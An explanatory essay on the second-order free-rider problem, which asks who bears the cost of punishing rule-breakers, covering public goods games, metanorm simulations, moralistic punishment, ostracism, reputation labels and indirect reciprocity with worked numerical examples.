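# The second-order free-rider problem: who pays to punish rule-breakers?

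## Why punishing a rule-breaker is itself a public good

The second-order free-rider problem arises in groups that have no court or police to enforce their rules. Members must punish rule-breakers themselves, by confronting them, refusing to trade with them or cutting off help. Those who punish give up time, money or safety. If the punishment improves conduct, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did not help punish. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the job to others, and if everyone does so, nobody enforces the rules.

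The second-order free-rider problem is a special case of the free-rider problem in public goods. A public good is something that, once supplied to one member of a group, cannot feasibly be withheld from the rest, such as street lighting. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the example of queues at American petrol stations during the 1979 oil crisis. Everyone waiting benefited from an orderly line but could have saved time by cutting in. A driver who cuts in is a first-order free rider, someone who benefits from a public good, or from others keeping a rule, without contributing or complying. Drivers fought over queue-jumping, and one motorist was shot dead for it. Anyone who gets out of the car to stop a queue-jumper therefore takes a risk on behalf of everybody further back. A driver who waits his turn but leaves others to bear the burden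 of punishing queue-jumpers is a second-order free rider.

### The public goods game

Economists study these choices with the linear public goods game. Each of n players receives y tokens, puts some number g of them into a common project and keeps the rest, and all choose at the same time. Fehr and Gächter write the payoff of player i as

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

Here a is the amount every player receives for each token in the project, no matter who contributed it. Because a is below 1 and na is above 1, each token returns less than one token to its contributor but more than one to the group as a whole.

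With the values Fehr and Gächter used, four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to the project returns 0.4 tokens to each player, or 1.6 in total. A player who contributes all 20 gets 8 back, so contributing costs him 12 tokens whatever the others do. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44, his own 20 plus 24 from the project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* identifies this structure as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does best by contributing nothing, but all do worse if nobody contributes than if everyone does.

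### Adding punishment

Now the players can see who contributed what, and each can pay to fine another. One token spent on punishment removes 3 from the target, so the fine-to-fee ratio (the target's loss divided by the punisher's cost) is 3. *Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares ways of designing rules for groups of AI agents, uses the same price. Theorists usually leave the numbers open. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for instance, each punisher pays γ to take β from every defector, requiring only that β > γ > 0.

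The fourth player gained 12 tokens by free riding, so a fine must exceed 12 tokens to make it unprofitable. Spending 5 tokens on punishment takes 15 from him, which leaves him with 29, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. Suppose one contributor pays those 5 tokens and the free rider contributes in the next round.

| Player | Round 1 before punishment | Round 1 after punishment | Round 2 | Total |
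|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 24 | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| Each of the other two contributors | 24 | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Free rider | 44 | 29 | 32 | 61 |

If nobody had punished the free rider and nothing had changed, each contributor would have earned 48 tokens over the two rounds. The free rider's reform is therefore worth 8 tokens to every other member. The punisher keeps 3 of those after paying to punish, while the two contributors who didn't punish keep all 8, which makes them the second-order free riders. In the first round, the punisher ends up with 19 tokens, less than the 20 everyone would have had without the project.

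That 5-token difference between people who behaved equally well towards the project illustrates the second-order free-rider problem. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) make the evolutionary argument that, because punishers give something up for a benefit everyone shares, second-order free riders should end up better off, and a disposition to punish should die out unless something else supports it.

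The punishment destroys 20 tokens, 5 from the punisher and 15 from the free rider. Each round in which he then contributes adds 12 tokens to the four players' combined total, so the punishment leaves the group better off only if he contributes for at least two rounds.

The 8 tokens may also understate what bystanders receive, because a credible threat of punishment reassures people who are willing to contribute only if others do. *Punishing free riders* (Shinada and Yamagishi, 2007) separated this effect from deterrence in a one-shot game among students at Hokkaido University, with the experimenter imposing the penalties. Players gave an average of 240 of their 800 yen when there was no penalty, 346 when they knew that they alone faced a possible penalty, and 435 when all three group members faced one. The statistical evidence for the second increase is weaker, but it suggests that punishers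 also give people confidence that others will contribute, and bystanders can benefit from that confidence without punishing anyone.

### Strangers and lasting groups

In the two-round example, the punisher is still in the group when the free rider reforms, but often he is not. Suppose the organisers reshuffle the groups so that no two players ever meet twice, as Fehr and Gächter did in one of their treatments. The reformed free rider's contributions then benefit other people, and the punisher recovers none of the 5 tokens he spent. Players who care only about their own earnings will therefore not punish. They can all work this out in advance, so the punishment stage doesn't change what they do in the first stage, and nobody contributes. Reasoning from the last step to the first in this way is called backward induction.

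In a group that stays together, punishing can be profitable. If a 5-token punishment has a chance p of reforming the free rider, the punisher can expect to get back 8p tokens in one further round, so punishing is profitable if p is above five eighths. With ten rounds to go and a lasting reform, a chance of one in sixteen is enough to break even. A purely selfish member can therefore have good reason to punish, but he gains more if one of the other two contributors does it, since he then collects the same 8 tokens a round and keeps his 5. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's costly act is enough for all, so each hopes another will act. Punishing is never profitable among strangers, whereas in a lasting group several people may each profit from it, and the rule still goes unenforced if each waits for the rest.

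Even a lasting group does not escape backward induction if everybody knows when the game will end. In the final round no future conduct remains to improve, so no selfish player punishes and none contributes. Punishment in the round before cannot change that, so it too is pointless, and the argument runs back to the first round. Fehr and Gächter told their players that each condition would last exactly ten rounds, and the standard prediction for their fixed groups was therefore the same as for their strangers: no punishment and no contributions. For punishment to pay a selfish player, the end must be open, or he must doubt that the others will follow the reasoning all the way. (The players in both kinds of group punished anyway, which is a matter for the laboratory evidence.)

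The cost of punishing also varies more than a rate of 1 to 3 implies. Fehr and Gächter let players assign punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings. The first two points against any one target cost 1 token each, the next two cost 2 tokens each, and the cost per point continued to rise up to a limit of ten points. Three points cut a free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, which is again enough. One player assigning all three points pays 4 tokens. Three players assigning one each pay only 3 tokens in total, but all three must choose to punish.

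### Where the problem was first set out

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act for a common interest merely because they share it. They need what he called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty given to each person according to whether they contributed. Examples include the fine in the four-player game and a threat against strike-breakers.

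Olson explained how a selective incentive changes the decision of the person who receives it, but he said much less about why anyone would supply it. The sociologist Pamela Oliver addressed this gap in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), arguing that using a selective incentive "provides a public good" and so also invites free riding. She credited the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer with making a version of the point in 1970. They had treated it as fatal to Olson's remedy because, if it is always irrational to contribute to a common good, it must also be irrational to help provide the incentives that make others contribute.

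Oliver thought that they gave up too early, and the four-player game supports her view. Contributing and punishing are separate decisions with separate costs. On her account, it is rational to contribute when the rewards for contributing plus the penalties for not contributing exceed the net cost of contributing, which here is 12 tokens. It is rational to supply an incentive when the expected improvement in other people's conduct is worth more to the supplier than the incentive costs him. Here he would spend 5 tokens for a possible gain of 8 a round. A player could therefore sensibly refuse to contribute 20 tokens himself and still spend 5 to make somebody else contribute.

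Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, examined this combination, which he called hypocrisy. He found that cooperation was surprisingly robust at the second level compared with the first, and concluded that hypocrites may help start and sustain collective action. The second-order problem is therefore a real obstacle to enforcement without a central authority, but it does not prove that such enforcement is impossible.

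Oliver also explained why groups that need nearly everyone's cooperation end up relying on punishment despite its difficulties. As more people cooperate, there are more people to reward and fewer to punish, so rewarding costs more and punishing costs less. To make contributing worthwhile through rewards alone, someone would have to give each contributor more than 12 tokens, or more than 48 a round if all four players contribute. If everyone believes a threat of punishment, nobody has to carry it out, so it costs almost nothing to maintain.

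She saw two drawbacks. First, when compliance is high, enforcers have little to gain and stop enforcing. Violations then gradually rise until enforcement is worthwhile again, a cycle she observed in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren. Second, people who are punished may retaliate in anger, which is known as counter-punishment. If the free rider in the example spends 2 tokens on revenge at the same 1-to-3 rate, the punisher loses another 6. His total loss is then 11 tokens, more than the 8 he would gain if the free rider reformed for one round.

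The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished elementary cooperation, which is contributing to the good itself, from instrumental cooperation, which is contributing to the arrangements that make others contribute. A summary of his 1993–94 research project in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, describes how instrumental cooperation may take no extra effort or resources. If members tie their own contributions to what others do, the prisoner's dilemma can turn into an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the others cooperate. The familiar case is tit-for-tat between two people, where one sanctions the other for ceasing to help by ceasing to help in return, which requires nothing extra.

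Withdrawing contributions works less well in a group of four. If the three contributors respond to a free rider by stopping, all four end up with 20 tokens, although each contributor had been earning 24 despite the free rider. Contributors pay for fines because withdrawal can't target the free rider alone.

### Does the problem repeat without end?

A group could punish members who fail to punish free riders, but this creates another free-rider problem. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* describes the general idea that higher-order sanctions, whether threats or promises, might sustain the sanctions below them. Whoever imposes these higher-order sanctions must also use their own resources. If one contributor fines another for standing by, everyone benefits from more reliable punishment of free riders, so a third-order free rider can leave that job to others. Punishing him raises a fourth-order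 problem, and so on.

The regress is less damaging than it looks, because the stakes need not be the same at each level. Shinada and Yamagishi report that several evolutionary theorists argue that the cost of punishing shrinks as the order rises. In the four-player example, contributing costs 12 tokens every round. If a free rider turns up in one round out of ten, a member who always pays 5 tokens to punish him spends an average of half a token a round. If someone fails to punish in one of every ten such cases, and punishing that person also costs 5 tokens, always doing so costs an average of a twentieth of a token a round. At some level the saving from free riding becomes so small that a weak force, such as a slight wish to conform or a minor gain in reputation, can outweigh it.

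That calculation holds only if violations and failures to punish are both already rare. In a group where most people free ride and nobody punishes, a would-be enforcer at any level would have many people to punish and would bear the full burden each time. The argument therefore explains how enforcement could survive once it is common, but not how it became common. A metanorm, a norm that members should also punish those who fail to punish violators, could replace the series of separate rules.

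### Peer, pool and third-party punishment

So far, each punisher has decided alone, after seeing a violation, and paid for the punishment himself. This is peer punishment. In pool punishment, members fund a punishing body before any violation occurs, as when a village pays a watchman.

A pool moves the free-rider problem from punishing to funding. If the four players want 5 tokens available every round, each pays 1.25, and anyone who contributes to the project but not to the pool saves that amount. Players also pay in rounds when nobody breaks the rule, whereas a peer punisher pays only when there is someone to punish. But a pool makes second-order free riders easier to find, because a missing payment shows up at once. With peer punishment, no one can tell who would have punished a rule-breaker if everybody complies.

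Both forms differ from a penalty that members give up nothing to impose. *Internal vs. External* reserves the term "costly peer-to-peer punishment" for rules under which an agent gives up something to reduce another's payoff. If the game's software or an experimenter deducts the fine, the players have no second-order problem, because the burden of punishing already falls on someone outside the group.

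Third-party punishment is defined by who was harmed, not by who pays for the punishment. A second party is the victim of the violation, and a third party is an outsider who learns of it. In the public goods game every contributor is a victim, 8 tokens worse off for each person who holds back, so peer punishers there have at least a small grievance of their own. An outsider has lost nothing and, like the player whose group dissolves after every round, will gain nothing if the offender behaves better next time. Yet third parties may be the only people available to enforce rules whose violation hurts nobody in particular, such as a norm that citizens should vote. A third party may act at his own expense, like a passer-by who scolds a litterer, or be paid from a pool, like a police officer.

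## Models in which those who fail to punish are punished

In his 1986 paper *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod used computer simulations of a game in which players could punish only rule-breakers, and the norm usually collapsed. To test whether a metanorm could keep punishment going, he then let players also punish anyone who had seen a violation and ignored it. That seemed to save the norm, but nearly twenty years later two other researchers ran the same model for longer and found that the norm usually collapsed even with the metanorm.

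### Axelrod's norms game

The norms game has 20 players, and in each round every player gets one chance to defect, meaning to break the norm. A defector gains 3 points and each of the other 19 players loses 1, so each defection lowers the group's total by 16. Each player ends the round with −16 points if everyone defects and 0 if nobody does.

Each time a player has a chance to defect, the program randomly picks a probability S, between 0 and 1, that any given onlooker will see the defection. The player knows S before deciding. An onlooker who sees a defection can take 9 points from the defector by giving up 2 of his own, a fine-to-fee ratio of 4.5.

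Each player has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. He defects whenever his boldness is greater than S, and his vengefulness is the probability that he punishes a defection he has seen. Both traits run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, and the program assigns them at random at the start. After four rounds, players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations then alter some of the copies. The copying can represent imitation as well as inheritance, because it requires only that successful strategies gain more followers.

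If the other 19 players are fully vengeful, a defector can expect to lose 171 × S points in fines, so the 3 points gained by defecting exceed the expected fines only when S is below 1 in 57. But vengefulness lowers a player's own score. If every player has a boldness of one half (a value between two of the model's steps, used to keep the arithmetic simple), each defects at half of his chances, and a given onlooker sees a quarter of those defections. A fully vengeful player watching 19 others punishes about 2.4 defections a round and loses 4.75 points by doing so. Each of the others loses 1.1 points on average to his fines, so he falls about 3.6 points a round behind a neighbour who never punishes. Any benefit from making boldness unprofitable goes equally to all 20 players, so it does not close this gap.

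Vengeful players therefore leave fewer copies. As they disappear, defecting becomes safer. Once everyone's vengefulness has fallen to one seventh, defecting is profitable whenever S is below about 1 in 8. Boldness then rises and the norm collapses.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm should be in a state of collapse most of the time. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. They also showed mathematically that, if the traits can vary continuously, the only stable state is full boldness and no vengefulness.

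### Punishing the bystanders

In the metanorms game, a player who sees a defection and does not punish it may be punished himself. Each of the 18 other onlookers notices his inaction with the same probability S and, if he notices, punishes it with a probability equal to his own vengefulness. As before, the target loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

With a metanorm, a bystander who ignores a defection when everyone is fully vengeful can expect to lose 162 × S points, whereas one who punishes it loses 2. He loses less by ignoring it only when S is below 1 in 81. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

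Galan and Izquierdo found the same thing over 100 generations, but the result reversed over longer runs. It also changed when they varied several details of the model that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily.

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's values, 100 generations | Established in almost all runs |
| Axelrod's values, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
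| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Cost and fine for punishing bystanders cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed |
| Successful players chosen by random pairwise contests | Collapsed almost always in the long run |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost all runs |

The norm is vulnerable because, when it holds, the only defections left are those that almost nobody can see. Galan and Izquierdo put the stable level of boldness at 4/169, or about 0.024. At that level, the defections that are seen have an average S of about 1 in 63, not far above the 1 in 81 at which a bystander can safely do nothing. The simulated traits move in steps of a seventh, so the closest possible value to 0.024 is zero. At zero boldness nobody defects, so vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score and changes only by chance.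 If it drifts low, the next bold mutant faces little punishment.

This also explains the odd last row of the table. A greater temptation to defect keeps some violations happening in plain view, so bystanders who ignore them get caught and vengefulness stays high. Lowering the fine for defectors has much the same effect.

Reducing the fines for bystanders is probably the most damaging change, because the smaller fines are more realistic than Axelrod's. In his version, a player can gain 3 points a round by defecting, lose up to 171 for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Yamagishi and Takahashi had already pointed out in 1994 that people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at those who don't complain about him.

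Galan and Izquierdo did not intend to criticize Axelrod, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power to run the model for so long. But they identified an assumption that matters more than any of the numbers. Axelrod gave each player a single trait, vengefulness, for punishing both defectors and bystanders. If these were separate traits, a player could punish defectors, leave the punishment of bystanders to others, and do better than those who did both. Axelrod's assumption excludes this player, who is the third-order free rider of the previous section.

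### Boyd and Richerson's moralists

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed a similar idea mathematically in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their model, players with a strategy called moralistic contribute, punish those who don't contribute, and punish those who fail to punish someone who deserves it. Players sometimes fail to contribute by mistake, so moralists always have something to punish.

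They found that a population of moralists can resist every rival strategy if being punished costs enough. A simplified version of the condition compares what a lone deviant saves with what he loses. Suppose that contributing costs c, that each moralist pays k to impose a fine of p, and that a member of a group of n can expect to have to punish m others in a round. Someone who neither contributes nor punishes saves c + km and loses a fine to each of the other members, so moralism is stable if

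(n − 1)p > c + km.

In the four-player public goods game, contributing costs 12 tokens. If each moralist spends 2 tokens to remove 6, and each member fails to contribute by mistake in one round out of ten, so that m is 0.3, the deviant saves 12.6 tokens and loses 18. A second-order free rider, who contributes but ignores a violation, saves only 2 tokens and loses 12 even if two of the others punish him. He is easier to deter than the first-order free rider because he has less to gain.

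When one player contributes 20 tokens, the other three receive a total of 24, but the condition for stability does not include those 24 tokens. Moralists would therefore remain stable even if contributions benefited no one. A rule that every member must burn 12 tokens each round, or that members must harm one another, would meet the same condition if the fine for breaking it were larger than the cost of obeying. Boyd and Richerson included "or anything else" in their title because they showed that moralistic punishment can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

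### One rule for every order of punishment

A moralist punishes defectors and people who fail to punish them, but this leaves open who punishes those who let the non-punishers off. In the theory of repeated games, which studies what behavior players can sustain when they interact repeatedly, a single rule solves this problem: contribute, and punish whoever last failed to follow this rule.

The rule covers offences of every order because it refers to itself. Suppose player A does not contribute. The others must now punish A, and if B doesn't, B has broken the rule too. In the next round the others must punish B, and anyone who doesn't becomes the next target. Players need to know only who broke the rule in the last round, not whether the offence was of the second order or the fifth. At each step, a player punishes as long as receiving one punishment would be worse for him than carrying one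 out.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, modeled the punishment of non-punishers in groups that punish by expulsion. Each round opens with a vote in which any member can expel any other for that round with a single blackball. The remaining members then decide whether to cooperate. A member who cooperates loses X, and a member outside the group loses Y, which is larger than X. Members also produce more per head when more of them cooperate, so expelling someone usually hurts the group.

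Under Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's Banishment strategy, members cooperate and blackball anyone who broke its rules the last time he had a choice. Rule-breakers include defectors, members who blackballed without cause, members who failed to blackball a defector, members who failed to blackball those members, and so on. An expelled player returns after one round with a clean record.

Banishment works even when everybody knows which round will be the last. Backward induction from a known final round destroyed cooperation in the previous section, but here it supports cooperation. Nobody cooperates in the final round, so a large group is worth no more to its members than a small one, and they lose nothing by expelling an offender. The threat of expulsion in that round is therefore believable, which makes members follow the rules in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier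 round. Expelling someone in an earlier round does harm the group, but a member who refuses to take part can't prevent the expulsion if anyone else casts a blackball, and he is expelled himself for refusing.

The argument generously assumes that everybody sees who cooperated, who blackballed whom, and who should have cast a blackball but did not. It also assumes that members lose nothing by casting one. In the final round, members are indifferent about expelling an offender. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen acknowledge that a direct cost, such as a tax to pay for a prison, would stop them from doing so, and that cooperation would then unravel from the last round back to the first.

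Their remedy is "a little morality", a small pleasure in blackballing people who deserve it. This breaks the tie in the final round, makes the cooperative outcome the only equilibrium, and can outweigh a small loss from voting to punish. It can be much weaker than the morality needed to make people contribute, since it only has to outweigh that loss. But the second-order problem remains unsolved if members are purely selfish, lose something by punishing, and know which round is the last.

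Hirshleifer and Rasmusen contrast their model with an earlier one by Thompson and Faith (1981), in which players have ranks and each commits in advance to punishing those below him. That also ends the regress, because nobody needs to punish the player at the top. But that player gets the outcome he likes best, so in a prisoner's dilemma he defects while everyone else cooperates.

### Enforcement among people who rarely meet twice

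The economist Michihiro Kandori asked how much players need to know for such a rule to work. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), people play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. The victim of a defection may never meet the offender again, so any punishment has to come from others in the community.

Kandori first assumed that players know nothing beyond their own experience. A player whose partner cheats him cheats everyone he meets from then on, those partners do the same, and cooperation breaks down throughout the community. Fear of this outcome can deter the first defection if players are patient enough. But the punishment falls on the innocent as well as the guilty, and a single mistake can set it off. The first victim may also prefer to go on cooperating, because retaliating speeds the collapse. In Kandori's model, the victim retaliates only if he loses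 enough by cooperating with a cheat.

Kandori then let every player carry a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. His current partner can see the label and doesn't need to know his history, because the label summarises it. A player who breaks the rule is labelled guilty for a time, and the rule requires his partners to defect against him. A partner who cooperates with a guilty player also breaks the rule and becomes guilty. With these labels, patient players can sustain any outcome that benefits them all.

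Kandori's labels require less of each player than Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's open votes, but someone has to keep them accurate and up to date. Punishing in his model also requires no immediate sacrifice, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating with a guilty partner. Neither model therefore shows that people would give up substantial earnings to punish, which was the difficulty in the four-player game.

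### Seeing who failed to punish

All of these rules need a way to recognise someone who should have punished and didn't. Axelrod made failing to punish exactly as visible as the original offence. In ordinary life it is harder to see, because an observer must know that the offence took place, that the bystander noticed it, and that the bystander did nothing about it, even in private.

In *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) argue that the problem gets harder with each order of punishment. A player who free rides only on the highest order contributes and punishes like everyone else at every lower order, so others can hardly tell him apart from a full enforcer. They also describe in general terms the drift that undermined Axelrod's norm, in which punishers dwindle by chance once everybody contributes.

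One answer is that real groups never reach perfect compliance. Sasaki and colleagues observe that cooperation may last better if some free riders always remain, and Galan and Izquierdo's result with the higher temptation supports this. Boyd and Richerson's players keep making mistakes, so moralists regularly have offences to punish and can see who fails to punish them. By this argument, the rules most at risk are those that people almost never break, because nobody finds out whether the enforcers are still willing to act.

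Defenders can also point out that not everyone has to see an offence if those who do will report it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest a version of Banishment for workplaces in which employees tell the manager about a shirker instead of blackballing him. Telling costs them very little, and the manager carries out the punishment. Of course, reporting is itself a service to others that people could leave undone. But Kamei and Putterman (2015) found in a laboratory experiment that most cooperators paid to report a partner who had defected, even though they had nothing material to gain, when the report could cost the defector future earnings and help his next partner. This is good evidence that people will help maintain labels like Kandori's. It is weaker support for the full rule, because the participants reported defectors, and the rule also needs reports of people who let defectors off. (Whether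 people will actually punish non-punishers is a separate experimental question.)

### How enforcement could begin

Moralists are safe when they are common, but a few of them in a population of defectors are in serious trouble. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, give the condition for a simpler case in which everyone either contributes and punishes or does neither. If x is the share of punishers, P the loss from being punished, K the cost of punishing and C the cost of contributing, punishers do better than defectors when

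Px > K(1 − x) + C.

With the values from their simulations (P = 0.5, K = 0.1 and C = 0.1), punishers need to make up more than a third of a large group. Below that share, they have too many people to punish and too little effect on each, and their numbers fall. Above it, the punishment they impose outweighs what they lose by punishing. The condition does not explain how punishers would reach a third in the first place. Axelrod's simulations don't explain this either, because he assigned vengefulness at random, so its average began at about one half.

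Boyd and Richerson's partial answer is that punishing can benefit a person even when nobody else does it, if he gains more from making the rest of the group cooperate than he loses by punishing them. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that such punishers cannot exceed a modest share of the population, because people who contribute without punishing benefit from the punishers' efforts without bearing the burden of punishing. The population ends up with a few punishers and many second-order free riders, which may still be enough to give moralists a start.

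Enforcement can also begin with what Heckathorn calls hypocritical cooperation, in which someone defects himself but makes others comply. A hypocrite recovers the cost of starting enforcement sooner than an enforcer who also contributes. In the four-player game, everyone earns 20 tokens a round when nobody contributes. Suppose one player spends 15 tokens to fine each of the other three 15 tokens, and all three contribute from then on. If he contributes nothing himself, he ends the first round with 5 tokens and earns 44 in the second, for a total of 49, compared with 40 if he had done nothing. An honest enforcer who contributes 20 tokens from the start ends the first round 7 tokens in debt and earns 32 in the second, for a total of 25. He needs four rounds to come out ahead.

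Axelrod's game also allows hypocrites, since a player can be both bold and vengeful. Galan and Izquierdo describe a population in which only two players are bold and nobody is vengeful. If either of the two started punishing, he would overtake the other and have the highest score of all. But this advantage is limited, because it comes partly from lowering his rival's score, and once enforcement has spread, he becomes a target himself. In the four-player game, a 15-token fine would exceed the 12 tokens he saves by not contributing, so he could no longer profit from free-riding.

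Enforcers could also wait to punish until there are enough of them. The title of a 2010 paper by Boyd and colleagues claims that coordinated punishment "can proliferate when rare", and the blogger Dienekes (2010) explains the idea with a sheriff who raises a posse before he goes after a gang. Each member faces less danger than he would alone, and the posse is more likely to succeed. This is a promising answer to the problem of rarity, but it works by making punishment less dangerous for each enforcer, so it does not depend on punishing those who don't join.

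### Harmful norms

If self-enforcing punishment can sustain any rule, it can sustain a bad one. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show this with an example in which six players choose, in each of two rounds, between following a custom and taking a better action. Each player earns 25 points in a round if all six follow the custom and 100 if all six take the better action. Without ostracism, they would all take the better action in both rounds and finish with 200 points each.

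Suppose the group expels anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, and an expelled player loses 150 points in the second. A player who breaks it alone earns 40 and then loses 150. A player who keeps it earns 25, and then 100 in the second round, when the threat has gone and everyone abandons the custom. Each player therefore follows a custom that leaves all of them with 125 points instead of 200. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention duelling and the refusal to hire Black workers as practices that fear of exclusion could sustain.

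Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also point out that the better outcome remains an equilibrium of the same game. Many theorists would expect players who can talk to each other to choose it, because it is simpler and leaves everyone better off, but Hirshleifer and Rasmusen think history and psychology can leave a society with the worse equilibrium. Talking is also risky if people are punished for questioning the norm, although their model doesn't include that possibility.

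Evolutionary theorists have a different defence, based on competition between groups. Moralists may be able to stabilise any behaviour within a group, but groups that enforce useful rules should prosper and grow, while those that enforce wasteful ones should shrink or copy their neighbours. Useful rules should therefore spread over time.

Powers and colleagues tested whether this argument holds when antisocial punishment is possible. Earlier models had mostly ruled it out by letting players punish only defectors. Their simulated population contains defectors who punish contributors, contributors who punish defectors, and two types who never punish. The players form groups, reproduce according to how well they do, then disperse and form new groups, so members of successful groups make up more of the next population.

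In a large group with only the two punishing types, the contributors do better than their opponents only if they make up more than seven twelfths of the group, compared with one third when their opponents don't punish. Powers and colleagues found that antisocial punishers could prevent cooperation from evolving under a range of group sizes and rates of dispersal. Competition between groups favours useful norms, but in their model it was often too weak to displace a harmful norm that was already being enforced.

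## Models that sustain punishment without punishing non-punishers

A metanorm works only if members notice that a bystander did nothing and then punish him for it. Other theorists assume that second-order free riders go unpunished and ask how punishers could survive alongside them. In some of their models, punishing takes very little from the punisher or even spares him a loss, while in others he gains enough from it to act alone. Most of these models explain how punishment lasts better than how it begins.

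### When there is almost nobody to punish

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) starts from a difference between contributing and punishing. In the four-player game, a player loses 12 tokens by contributing, however many others free ride, but the loss from punishing grows with the number of free riders. If two of the four players free ride, a punisher who spends 5 tokens on each ends the round 10 tokens behind a contributor who never punishes. If one player free rides in only one round out of ten, the punisher falls behind by an average of just half a token per round.

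Once punishers are common, weak competition between groups is therefore enough to sustain them in this model. Within each group, people tend to copy whoever earns more, so punishers slowly lose ground to contributors who don't punish. But groups with many punishers have few free riders, so they tend to win conflicts with other groups and replace them. Competition between groups has to make up for a loss of only half a token a round to sustain punishers, compared with 12 tokens to sustain unprotected contributors. Boyd and colleagues conclude that punishment and cooperation can both persist in large groups, even among unrelated people who meet once and anonymously.

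The groups must also stay different. If people move between groups often enough, every group ends up with a similar share of punishers, and competition between groups no longer favours punishment. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, think that human populations mix too much for genetic differences between groups to last, so they base their explanation on learning instead.

In their model, people copy those who do well, but they also copy the majority. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how much weight they give to the majority. Without punishment, α would have to exceed one half to keep contributing common, and with that much conformity no new practice could spread, however useful it was. With a single round of punishment, and with punishers already common, α needs to exceed only about

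eφ/ρ,

where e is the chance that someone who means to contribute fails to, φ is the cost of punishing and ρ is the loss to the target. If people make one mistake in ten and the fine-to-fee ratio is 3, that comes to about 0.03. (The full model adds rounds in which people punish non-punishers, which lets even weaker conformity do the job.)

Conformity works against punishment when punishers are rare, because copying the majority then means not punishing. Henrich and Boyd also accept that conforming in this setting lowers a person's genetic fitness. They argue that people do it anyway because conforming usually helps them with harder questions, such as what to eat or whom to marry, and they can't easily tell when it doesn't. This argument is more believable when punishing costs half a token a round than when it costs 10, since people are likely to notice a large and regular loss.

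### Refusing help to free riders

A punisher is at no disadvantage if punishing saves him money. In the four-player game, contributors who withdraw from the common project hurt each other as well as the free rider. But people also do each other individual favours, and they can refuse one person a favour without affecting anyone else.

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) combines a one-off group project with a later period of mutual aid. Members of the group first decide whether to contribute to the project, at a net personal cost of C. In each round of mutual aid, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give him a benefit b at a cost c, where b is larger than c. After each round, another follows with probability w, so mutual aid lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

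Everyone starts in good standing. A member who doesn't contribute to the project loses his standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing loses his own standing until he next helps somebody. "Shunners" contribute to the project and help only people in good standing, although with probability e they fail to help when they mean to. When almost everybody is a shunner, a defector who neither contributes nor helps does worse than they do if

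((n − 1)/n) × (b − c) × (1 − e)(1 − we)/(1 − w) > C.

The left side is the total a member can expect to gain from mutual aid while it lasts. In a group of four, each member needs help in a quarter of the rounds, when he receives 3b, and pays c in the rest. His average gain is therefore ¾(b − c) per round, before accounting for mistakes. If b is 2 tokens, c is 1, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 20 and contributing costs 12 tokens, mutual aid has to last about 18 rounds on average for the threat of exclusion to work.

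The second-order free rider in this model is a "cooperator", who contributes to the project and tries to help everyone, including people in bad standing. He does worse than a shunner because he pays c for favours that a shunner can refuse without harming his reputation. When somebody else makes a mistake, a shunner can save the cost of a favour, whereas in most models punishers have to punish one more person at their own expense. The rest of the group bears the burden of the punishment, since the refused favour would have been worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver.

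In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* (2005), Fowler argued that Panchanathan and Boyd had left out people who accept aid without giving it, and that cooperation unravels once such people appear. Under the model's rules, however, a contributor who refuses to help a deserving neighbour loses his standing, and shunners then stop helping him. Fowler's objection is therefore strongest where people can refuse to help without others finding out. Panchanathan and Boyd assumed that everybody knows everybody's record, and they did not analyse what happens when members disagree about who behaved well. Somebody also has to collect and pass on these records, which is a service to the whole group.

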